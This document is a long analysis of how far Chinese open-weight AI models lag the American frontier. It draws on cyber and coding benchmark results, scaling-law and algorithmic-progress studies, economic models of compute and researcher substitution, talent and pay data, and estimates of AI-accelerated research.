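The range comes from two kinds of test described in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. On 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated computer networks, where a model must complete a long chain of steps, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker because it rests on few scenarios. AISI also can't tell whether a model fails there because it lacks cyber skill or because it can't keep to a plan over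 a long task. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more uneven than GLM-5.2, matching Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but falling below the older and smaller Sonnet 4.5 in the networks.

CAISI found the same four-month lag for GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity. Across all the fields it tested, it judged the model similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, an overall lag of about six months. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall, whereas cybersecurity was one of V4 Pro's weakest fields, so the lag in one field can't be used as a measure of the overall lag.

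Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, leads the open-weight models on a separate Epoch AI index for cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that its score matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, liken it to their company's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April. SemiAnalysis was writing about GLM-5.3 by 21 August, so the two models came out less than five months apart. But Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its comparison concerns one kind of ability that both models have, not equal scores. Mythos Preview was also available only to selected partners, so by a strict definition it was never part of the public frontier.

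### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within hours it became the first Chinese model to top the coding leaderboard of the AI evaluator Arena, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). On the research firm Artificial Analysis's broader index, only these two models ranked above it.

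Fable 5 had been out for only about a month, so some observers concluded that the lag had almost disappeared. Flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag. The scores Moonshot itself published on 35 benchmarks were more mixed. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12.

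A week after the release, the government institutes UK AISI and CAISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. K3 did not reach the highest level on any task, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20.

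In a 32-step network simulation, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the simulation in one of ten attempts, whereas the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten.

Refusals don't explain these differences, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards and K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks. K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, a model one month older that scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 in the network. UK AISI and CAISI didn't convert the results into a lag in months. K3's overall cyber score on their scale is especially uncertain because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

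K3 therefore did best at writing attractive web pages and worst at long, difficult technical work. Estimates that combine many tests fall in between. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi put the model at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six. scaling01's backward estimate was four to five months.

### Gaps in per cent

Some comparisons express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look small. Stanford University researchers found a gap of 2.7% on a public leaderboard. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, October 2026) put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, but the main problem with its figure is that it is a percentage.

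Ratings have no natural zero, so a gap expressed as a percentage of a rating means little. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in the same week and were both at about GPT-5's level, but Kimi trailed the leader by 5% on Epoch AI's index, while DeepSeek trailed by 37% on CAISI's scale. On a chess-style rating scale, a leader with 1,500 points and a 2.7% lead is about 40 points ahead and would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Even a lead this small can correspond to several months of progress.

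Averages of test scores at least have a zero, so leads can be given as percentages, but the averages change when the tests do. In June 2026, Fable 5 was about 17% ahead of GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Hindustan Times. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a lead of 38%. Artificial Analysis revised its index between the two reports, so these figures don't show that the lead doubled.

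Ahmed also writes that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. This forecast is weaker evidence than the measurements, because Ahmed gives no method for it and treats Epoch AI's figure for cybersecurity as if it were the general lag.

### Whether the lag is growing or shrinking

The lag across many fields has been roughly stable when measured in months. Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind the leaders since 2023. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 about six months behind in June. Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models rose from three months to four. A single release can move the lag by as much as any of these changes, so none of them establishes a trend.

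In cybersecurity, the lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. Barry's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 is longer than most of AISI's range for GLM-5.2, but it comes from a different index, so it doesn't show that the lag has started growing. In front-end coding, as Arena measures it, the lag had disappeared by July 2026, at least for a time.

The overall gap has probably grown when measured in capability instead of time. On Epoch AI's index, a seven-month lag equals 3.5 points if the frontier rises by 6 points a year, as it did for models without reasoning, and 8 points at the recent rate of 14 points a year. CAISI's scores also suggest that progress has sped up. American models gained about 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, then about 260 in the eleven weeks between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. These are only three models, but they illustrate thezvi's remark that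 "the months are denser now".

The Decoder objects that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant one. Both can be right because they use different scales. The Artificial Analysis index averages test scores, which can't exceed 100%, so it behaves like the success rates in Fogelson and colleagues' argument. CAISI's scale has no upper limit and keeps growing with the odds of solving a task. SemiAnalysis adds that a single fixed set of benchmarks is misleading over long periods. The gap on old tests can close even if the leaders' advantage on harder work is growing.

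Under the simple formula, a follower's lag stays stable if its effective compute grows as fast as the leader's. If both grow 15-fold a year, a lag of four to eight months means the leader has about 2.5 to 6 times as much effective compute. A developer with a tenth of the leader's physical compute must then have made up a factor of about 1.6 to 4 in other ways.

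## How much AI progress depends on scale

The lag formula assumes that a good method helps a small training run as much as a large one. But some methods, such as transformers, save more compute the larger the run is. How much this holds back developers with limited resources depends on how much progress comes from such methods.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its training compute. The loss formula for meek models is one example, and its general form is

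*L* = *L*₀ + *A* × *C*^(−α)

Here *C* is training compute, *L*₀ is the floor, and *A* and α depend on the method. The last term, the reducible loss, falls by the same percentage each time compute doubles. An α of 0.093 was measured on small transformers, and at that value, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about a fifth.

A better method can lower *A*, which saves the same proportion of compute at every size. It can also raise the exponent α, which saves a larger proportion in larger runs. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements in pre-training were scale-dependent, meaning that the proportion they saved grew with compute.

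Suppose an old method has an α of 0.10, and a small test run uses one unit of compute and has a reducible loss of 1. A "halving" method needs half as much compute as the old method to reach the same loss, at every size. A "steeper" method raises α to 0.12 but leaves the test run's loss unchanged. The follower trains with 1,000 units and the leader with 10,000. The table shows their reducible losses and, in brackets, how many times as much compute the old method would need for the same loss.

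| Method | Follower | Leader | Gap in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.50 | 0.40 | 10× |
| Halving | 0.47 (2×) | 0.37 (2×) | 10× |
| Steeper | 0.44 (4×) | 0.33 (6.3×) | 16× |

The steeper method is better for both developers, but it widens the gap between them. It also looks useless in the small test.

### Where the gains from 2012 to 2023 came from

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of language models that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and six colleagues tried to trace this gain to individual innovations. They began with ablations, in which they replaced one part of a small transformer (3.6 million parameters) with an alternative and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a fixed loss.

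| Part of the model or training | Comparison | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| Position encoding (how the model represents word order) | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| Place of normalisation (rescaling of signals) | Before each block instead of after | 1.87× |
| Type of normalisation | RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09× |
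| Optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) | AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67× |
| Learning-rate schedule (how fast parameters change during training) | Three common schedules | Under 1.05× |

These savings don't multiply. When the researchers reverted four parts at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, while multiplying the individual results gives 3.55 times. An old part probably works worse in a model designed around newer parts than it did in its original model, so reverting parts one at a time overstates what each contributed.

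All the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. The researchers then multiplied this by estimates from other papers for improvements that are hard to test at this size: 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into pieces. The total was about 76×, or 1/290 of Ho's figure.

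To find the rest, they trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, on the same web text. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A transformer with four older parts had an exponent of 0.089, and the choice of optimiser also made little difference. The benefit of switching from LSTMs to transformers therefore depended on scale, while the later changes saved roughly the same proportion of compute at every size.

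The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The two models' scaling exponents imply that this gap widens about 2.4-fold each time the transformer's compute grows tenfold. Extrapolated to the compute that developers used in 2017, the gap is about 77-fold.

The other scale-dependent change was in how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule named after their model, Chinchilla. Gundlach's team calculated the difference between the two rules rather than testing it. Assuming DeepMind's formula is correct, they found that the older rule wastes compute by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023. It is unclear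 how many developers followed the older rule.

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for a notable model in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7 and everything else for 2.6. These multiply to about 3,360×, and the first two, which depend on scale, make up 88% of this on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 6.5 in Ho's 22,000 remains unexplained, perhaps because of better data or many small innovations that nobody tested.

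A developer that trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP throughout the 11 years would have gained perhaps 20×, or about 1.3× a year, compared with 2.1× a year for developers whose compute grew with the field. Small developers could use transformers too, but their runs were too small to get most of the benefit.

The totals are very uncertain because the researchers extrapolated to runs about 100,000 times larger than their own. If the difference between the two exponents is a quarter larger or smaller than measured, the total could be from 485× to 35,860×, though the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers spent years finding good settings for large transformers and few have done the same for large LSTMs.

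*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern. Three methods that work at any size together reduced the compute needed for a 165-million-parameter model by about 3.5×, while the estimated gain from transformers in large runs is 10× to 50×. The transformer estimate comes from the literature, so the paper is only partly independent support.

Better data may matter more than any of these changes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, and found that data contributed more of the gain than model design. All these designs are transformers, so the comparison leaves out the switch from LSTMs. If the result holds, it is good news for developers with limited resources, who can download the same public datasets as everyone else. Epoch AI notes that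 earlier estimates of progress mostly ignored both data quality and how progress depends on scale.

In the extreme case of scale dependence, all measured progress in methods would be a side effect of growing compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then reach the leader's present level only after its own compute had grown tenfold. At 5× a year, this would take 17 months instead of the 10 months given by the formula. A follower with constant compute would never reach that level.

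### Compute and company-specific methods

Data on recent models suggest that this extreme case doesn't hold today. For *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens and colleagues collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, mostly open-weight models from a public leaderboard. They left out reasoning models. They estimated training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens (the pieces of text in the training data) and measured performance with MMLU-Pro. Their regression is

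ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ *C* + *period* + *developer* + *remainder*

where *y* is the score after a correction for guessing. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The period term captures methods that all developers gained over time, and the developer term captures what one company does better across its models. The remainder is specific to each model.

The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. Dividing any other term by β gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would have the same effect. The period term for the latest models is 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, so shared methods reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of about 7.5 between the first and last periods. The term for the middle period is almost the same, so the regression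 shows no further shared progress after mid-2024.

Mertens and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of compute changed over time, as it would if new methods helped large runs more than small ones. The estimate of β rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This fits the finding that changes to transformers since 2017 have hardly affected the exponent. Neither study covers reinforcement learning for reasoning, which may behave differently.

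To explain progress at the frontier, the researchers compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, with the best model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute. The logarithm of the odds corresponding to these scores rose by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9 to this change, shared methods 0.7 and company-specific methods 0.3, while the model-specific remainder subtracted 1.3.

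Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold, and shared and company-specific methods contributed about equally to the drop. With small developers included, the compute needed fell almost 8,000-fold.

The average small developer needed about 61 times as much compute as the most efficient developer to reach a given score. Even within one company, compute efficiency varied 41-fold between models near the top and bottom of the range. The researchers still conclude that a developer without access to growing compute will probably fall behind at the frontier.

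### What the 61-fold spread measures

The 61-fold spread in efficiency compares major developers with small ones, and the most efficient developers, Nvidia and Microsoft, aren't short of compute. It therefore doesn't show that a constrained developer could become 61 times as efficient as the leader, which would easily make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Converted into compute, the regression's estimates are about 61× for both Nvidia and Microsoft, 23× for the Chinese start-up 01.AI, 13× for xAI (now SpaceXAI), 10× for OpenAI, 9× for Anthropic and 2.3× for DeepSeek. The estimates for the last four are imprecise.

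Part of the spread comes from how the researchers count compute. Their formula counts the compute used to train the model itself but leaves out the large amount used to train any larger model that helped. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the efficient model in the 15% comparison, by cutting down a larger model and training what was left on the larger model's outputs. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on text generated by larger models.

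The 41-fold variation within companies also depends on the test used. On a mathematics test it is 186-fold, which Mertens and colleagues interpret as a sign that some developers targeted mathematics. Tuning a model to a test can therefore make its developer look more efficient than it is.

Efficiency in small models also may not carry over to large ones. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, those from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have the highest estimated efficiency. DeepSeek's estimated efficiency is two to seven times lower than theirs, but the figures are too imprecise for a firm ranking, and the compute figures for the leading closed models are outside estimates.

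DeepSeek is probably more efficient than the regression suggests. The paper lists DeepSeek V3 at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches a calculation using all 671 billion of its parameters. But V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of them at a time. Epoch AI estimates only 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3.

This correction also weakens the case that compute explains nearly all progress at the frontier. To check their result, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates for closed models, which left DeepSeek V3 as the best remaining model, with a score of 73%. By their count, it used about 80 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. With Epoch AI's figure, the ratio is about five, and compute then accounts for only about 30% of the improvement, based on the regression's β.

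GPT-4.5 is also a doubtful basis for comparison. The −1.3 in its remainder means that its efficiency relative to OpenAI's other models was about 44 times lower than Llama 2 70B's efficiency relative to Meta's other models. Rich developers may use very large amounts of compute because they have it, and the data can't show how much less would have been enough.

The researchers' conclusion about growing compute is still plausible, because an efficiency advantage closes a gap only once. A developer that caught up through better methods would fall behind again if its effective compute then grew more slowly than the leader's.

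### Whether better methods have to favour large runs

Past methods may have favoured large runs because developers were looking for methods that did. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raise this possibility while discussing whether AI systems could speed up AI research without more compute. They illustrate scale-dependent progress with an extreme model,

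capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of methods and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Any further improvement in methods achieves nothing until compute grows.

But they add that companies with fast-growing compute had good reason to look for methods that use it well, and little reason to look for ones that make the most of small runs. Economists call it directed technical change when the resources people expect to have influence what they invent. A developer that expected its compute to stay limited might look for different methods and find some that the leaders had overlooked.

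Some evidence suggests that such a search can succeed. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. That is slightly faster than the 2.1× a year in Gundlach's reconstruction for the frontier. But training time is a loose measure of efficiency, and matching a fixed result from 2019 is much easier than setting a new record.

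DeepSeek's experience is less encouraging for this idea. Its final training run for V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Josephson attributes the saving to methods such as mixture-of-experts, but thinks the most important of them work best at large scale. DeepSeek's compute shortage led it to use compute more efficiently, but not to methods that favour small runs. Whether these methods depend on scale is open to dispute, since Gundlach's team treats mixture-of-experts as saving the same factor, at most 2×, at any scale.

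A method that improves efficiency more in small training runs than in large ones would narrow the gap even if everyone used it. If it made the follower's compute four times as effective and the leader's twice as effective, a tenfold gap in effective compute would shrink to fivefold. The method couldn't put the follower ahead once the leader knew about it, because a leader with ten times the compute could repeat the follower's run. To get ahead, the follower would have to keep the method secret or use it before the leader did.

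## Whether research effort can replace missing compute

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could try to compensate with more or better researchers, who might design experiments more carefully, discard weak ideas before testing them, and learn more from small training runs. This works only if researchers can replace experiments. Otherwise, the extra researchers soon run out of compute to test their ideas.

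### Substitutes and complements

In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company minimizing the cost of the same research will use σ% more compute per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At zero, the company needs them in a fixed proportion whatever their prices.

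The usual formula is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function,

*F* = [γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where *F* is research effort, *K* is research compute, *L* is the number of researchers and γ is the weight of compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ). The table shows how research effort grows when a developer hires more people but its compute stays the same, assuming equal weights. The last column shows how many researchers it needs to match a rival that has ten times its compute.

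| σ | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers | Unlimited researchers | Needed to match the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 1.47× | 4.6× | No limit | 2.5 times the rival's number |
| 1 | 1.41× | 3.2× | No limit | 10 times the rival's number |
| 0.7 | 1.38× | 2.4× | 5× | No number is enough |
| 0.1 | 1.08× | 1.08× | 1.08× | No number is enough |

Doubling the staff has nearly the same effect in the first three rows, so σ is hard to estimate from small changes. But σ determines whether extra researchers can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. If it is 0.7, even unlimited researchers would give the developer only half of its rival's research effort. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), this value comes from a study of American manufacturing, and sceptics of rapid AI progress have applied it to AI research.

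### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated headcount, wages, research compute and chip rental prices for each company and year, which gave them 27 observations. They then looked at how much compute per employee rose as wages rose relative to chip rental prices. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make researchers and compute easy to substitute for each other.

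Whitfill and Wu's second estimate counts experiments instead of compute. As frontier models grow, each test at close to full size needs more compute, so a fixed amount of compute allows fewer of them. To account for this, they added the compute of each company's training runs to the calculation and estimated σ at −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of experiments also increases.

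The answers differ because, relative to wages, computation became much cheaper over the decade while experiments at close to full size became more expensive. Experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than the price of computation fell. Over the same period, companies shifted their research budgets from wages towards compute. If compute is the right input, they were replacing people with it as it got cheaper. If experiments are the right input, companies spent more on them despite the rising price because people could not replace them.

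There is too little data to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of experiments each company could run, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts also include product and office staff. When they used only the 16 observations since 2020, the first estimate fell to 1.49. When they calculated compute prices another way, it fell to 0.89, just low enough to make compute and research effort complements. The second estimate never rose above 0.13 in their checks. A year later, in a paper with Cunningham and other colleagues, both economists called the findings inconclusive.

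Forethought offers one reason to doubt a value near zero. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so developers can run fewer experiments near full size. If they depended strictly on such experiments, progress in methods should have slowed, but it didn't, so they evidently learn a good deal from smaller tests.

Whether a developer with limited compute can run enough experiments depends on how large a model it wants to build. Denain and Wu estimate that Z.ai spent about seven times as much on other research as on its final training runs, and that the ratio at OpenAI was about nine. Z.ai could therefore test ideas for its own models almost as thoroughly as OpenAI could for its larger ones. But OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about $480 million, more than twice Z.ai's entire research compute budget. Z.ai could not have paid for those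 runs, let alone for experiments of similar size.

### What it costs to invent a method

Many useful methods came from experiments that a developer with limited compute could easily run. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for V3. For each one, he added up the compute used to train all the models in the original paper and noted the hardware. The transformer experiments used one machine with eight chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

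Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation because they are faster ways to get the same mathematical result. Researchers can check such a method without training a whole model, although they may need many chips at once. The test of ZeRO, a way of spreading training across many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

The other innovations are getting more expensive. The compute they required grew about 2.5-fold a year and their hardware about 2.1-fold, while the compute a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold. If these trends continue until 2028, a typical costly innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. That much compute costs a little over $2 million, which is still affordable. Z.ai's $216 million would have paid for almost a hundred such projects.

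Barnett also found that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half with no more hardware than eight H100s. Under a real limit, researchers could also have run smaller tests or used their chips for longer. Barnett concludes that limits on compute, including American export controls on chips, are unlikely by themselves to slow progress in methods much.

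The conclusion is too strong for a developer that has to find new methods itself, because research papers mostly leave out failed experiments. If one idea in 20 works and every test uses the same amount of compute, finding a useful method takes 20 times its reported compute. The estimates also exclude most of the later work confirming the methods in large models. Barnett could not include the unpublished methods of closed companies, and he left out post-training. He also counted all innovations equally, although the transformer contributed far more than most, mainly in large models.

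A developer with limited resources can discover an important method through experiments that need little compute, but that doesn't mean it will probably do so before the leaders. Epoch AI points out that scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on transformers all came from OpenAI and Google. Even if these inventions took little compute, both companies had plenty of it and could afford to hire many of the best researchers.

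### Fewer researchers with less experience

At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount, according to Zilan Qian of GovAI, an AI governance institute. Headcounts include salespeople, and DeepSeek seems to need few of them. Wu, Denain and Ho found in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) that only one of DeepSeek's 47 job advertisements was for a sales position. The difference in research staff may therefore be smaller than twentyfold.

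Chinese developers also hire less experienced people. In job advertisements, they ask for an average of 1.6 years of experience, while American laboratories ask for 5.5. The Chinese average rises to 3.4 years among advertisements that give a number. This is partly deliberate, since the Chinese government encourages companies to recruit at universities and DeepSeek's chief executive says he values ability over experience. But experienced staff are probably most useful where compute is scarce, because they have seen which small tests give misleading results.

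Few established Chinese AI researchers in America have returned to China. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot. A single returning researcher can matter a lot to a small developer, so the low number understates the effect.

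More researchers now stay in China from the start. The think tank Carnegie China studied 10,280 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2025 and found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022 (The Information, *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*). Among those with a first degree from China, 69% now work there, up from 57% (InfoCom, *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI*, 2026). Some researchers on Chinese frontier models have never studied, worked or published abroad (Hsiao, *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, 2026).

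The same study puts China's net loss of researchers at 1,729 and America's net gain at 2,145. These figures nearly match the difference between how many people in the sample studied in each country and how many work there, so they probably describe whole careers, not moves during 2025. Despite its net loss, China educates so many researchers that it has more of them than the United States.

A small company may not be able to hire AI researchers even if its country has many of them. A recruiter says in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) that about a dozen companies in China can still pay for heavy pre-training. These companies compete for the same specialists. Nearly 70 people left ByteDance's main model team within a year, about 30 of them for Tencent. Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up* notes that the Chinese government has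 restricted foreign travel for some AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, which may make these jobs less attractive.

### How much less they earn

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American pay conflict. Epoch AI estimates a twofold gap for junior researchers after adjusting for local prices. Qian puts Chinese pay at roughly an eighth of American pay. Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie China study, told an interviewer that Chinese pay is now fairly close to Silicon Valley's. The estimates probably refer to different people and kinds of pay.

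| Who is compared | China | United States | Chinese pay as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researchers | $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek | $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic | 29–57% |
| Average employee in China, base pay in the US | $203,000 at MiniMax | $250,000–445,000 at OpenAI | 46–81% |
| Highest packages | $2.8 million | Over $30 million | Under 10% |

The second row comes from World Journal's *這些行業年薪百萬不少見 中國公司更開「高50%」搶人才*. Its figures for OpenAI exclude company shares, which can be worth more than the salary. The American figure in the last row comes from Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers*, which reports that most researchers at American frontier laboratories earn around $1 million a year in total. An eighth of $1 million is $125,000, which is within the range for junior researchers at DeepSeek. A ratio of one half is therefore plausible for junior salaries, and a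 ratio of one eighth is plausible for total pay.

Ma's view may fit the largest Chinese companies. World Journal reports that ByteDance tries to offer researchers 50% more than OpenAI and Anthropic have offered them. Smaller developers can't afford to do this for many people. MiniMax spent about $84 million on its entire staff in 2025, roughly the pay of three of the best-paid researchers in America.

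A shortage of compute also makes it harder to recruit the researchers and engineers who might make up for it. Qian writes that researchers at Chinese companies have less freedom to try new ideas and find the work less exciting than research at the frontier. In America, senior engineers at Meta may accept a lower position at Anthropic to work on its models.

### Whether small teams have an advantage

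A small team may achieve more per person because people in large groups often duplicate each other's work. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in their equation for progress in methods by raising research effort to a power λ of at most 1. If λ were 0.5, a laboratory with 20 times the staff and 20 times the compute would progress only about 4.5 times as fast. The smaller laboratory would make about 4.5 times as much progress per researcher, but it would still be much slower overall.

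Small developers also tend to focus on one area. Wu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's and Moonshot's job advertisements are mostly for work on language models, while Alibaba and ByteDance also hire for robotics and wearable devices. Scarcity may also make small developers bolder in choosing methods, and Epoch AI credits DeepSeek's researchers with excellent judgement.

In June 2026 DeepSeek announced that it would at least double every department, according to *China's DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI* (Liu, 2026). Its managers apparently don't want the company to stay small. DeepSeek's success shows that a small staff can come close to the frontier, but there is little evidence that it succeeded because its staff was small.

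### When AI systems do the research

So far, a developer could at least choose between hiring people and renting chips. That choice disappears when AI systems do the research, because they run on chips too. Whitfill and Wu write the total amount of research labour as

*L* = *H* + *A* × *K*ᵢ / *c*

where *H* is the number of human researchers, *K*ᵢ is the compute for running AI researchers, *A* is the efficiency of the methods and *c* is the compute that one AI researcher needs at the starting efficiency.

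If a follower has as many human researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute, its research effort under the CES formula with equal weights is 46% of the leader's when σ is 2.6, 32% when σ is 1 and 24% when σ is 0.7. Once AI systems do nearly all the work, the follower has a tenth of the experiments and a tenth of the researchers, so its effort falls to 10% whatever the value of σ. This assumes that its AI researchers are as good as the leader's. To keep a tenth as many AI researchers as the leader, the follower would also have to increase its compute as fast as the leader does. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year.

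Cunningham and colleagues collected the laboratories' own measures of how far this has gone:

- Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code per day to its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive.
- When Anthropic compared choices about how to continue a research project, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers in 64% of cases, up from 50% for its models of 2025.
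- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

The companies that published these figures also sell the models. Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their own productivity gains at 1.4x to 2x.

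### Whether AI research can sustain itself

Better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether this feedback is strong enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. Their condition is

*r* × *s* × 6.5 > 1

The return to research, *r*, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Both are estimated to triple each year, so *r* is 1. The number *s* is the proportional gain in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on Epoch AI's index. The 6.5 converts efficiency gains into index points, so a 1% gain adds about 0.065 points. For the feedback to sustain itself, each additional point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%.

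Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity has risen fourfold since then, each point has raised it by about 9%. At that rate, a gain of one point leads to only about 0.6 of a further point, so the effect fades with each round.

Better data could easily change this result. If methods improve 10× a year, as Anson Ho estimates, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9%. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain is twofold, it comes to about 4% per point, which is too low even for the 7% threshold. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, so they don't rule out that the feedback will soon become self-sustaining.

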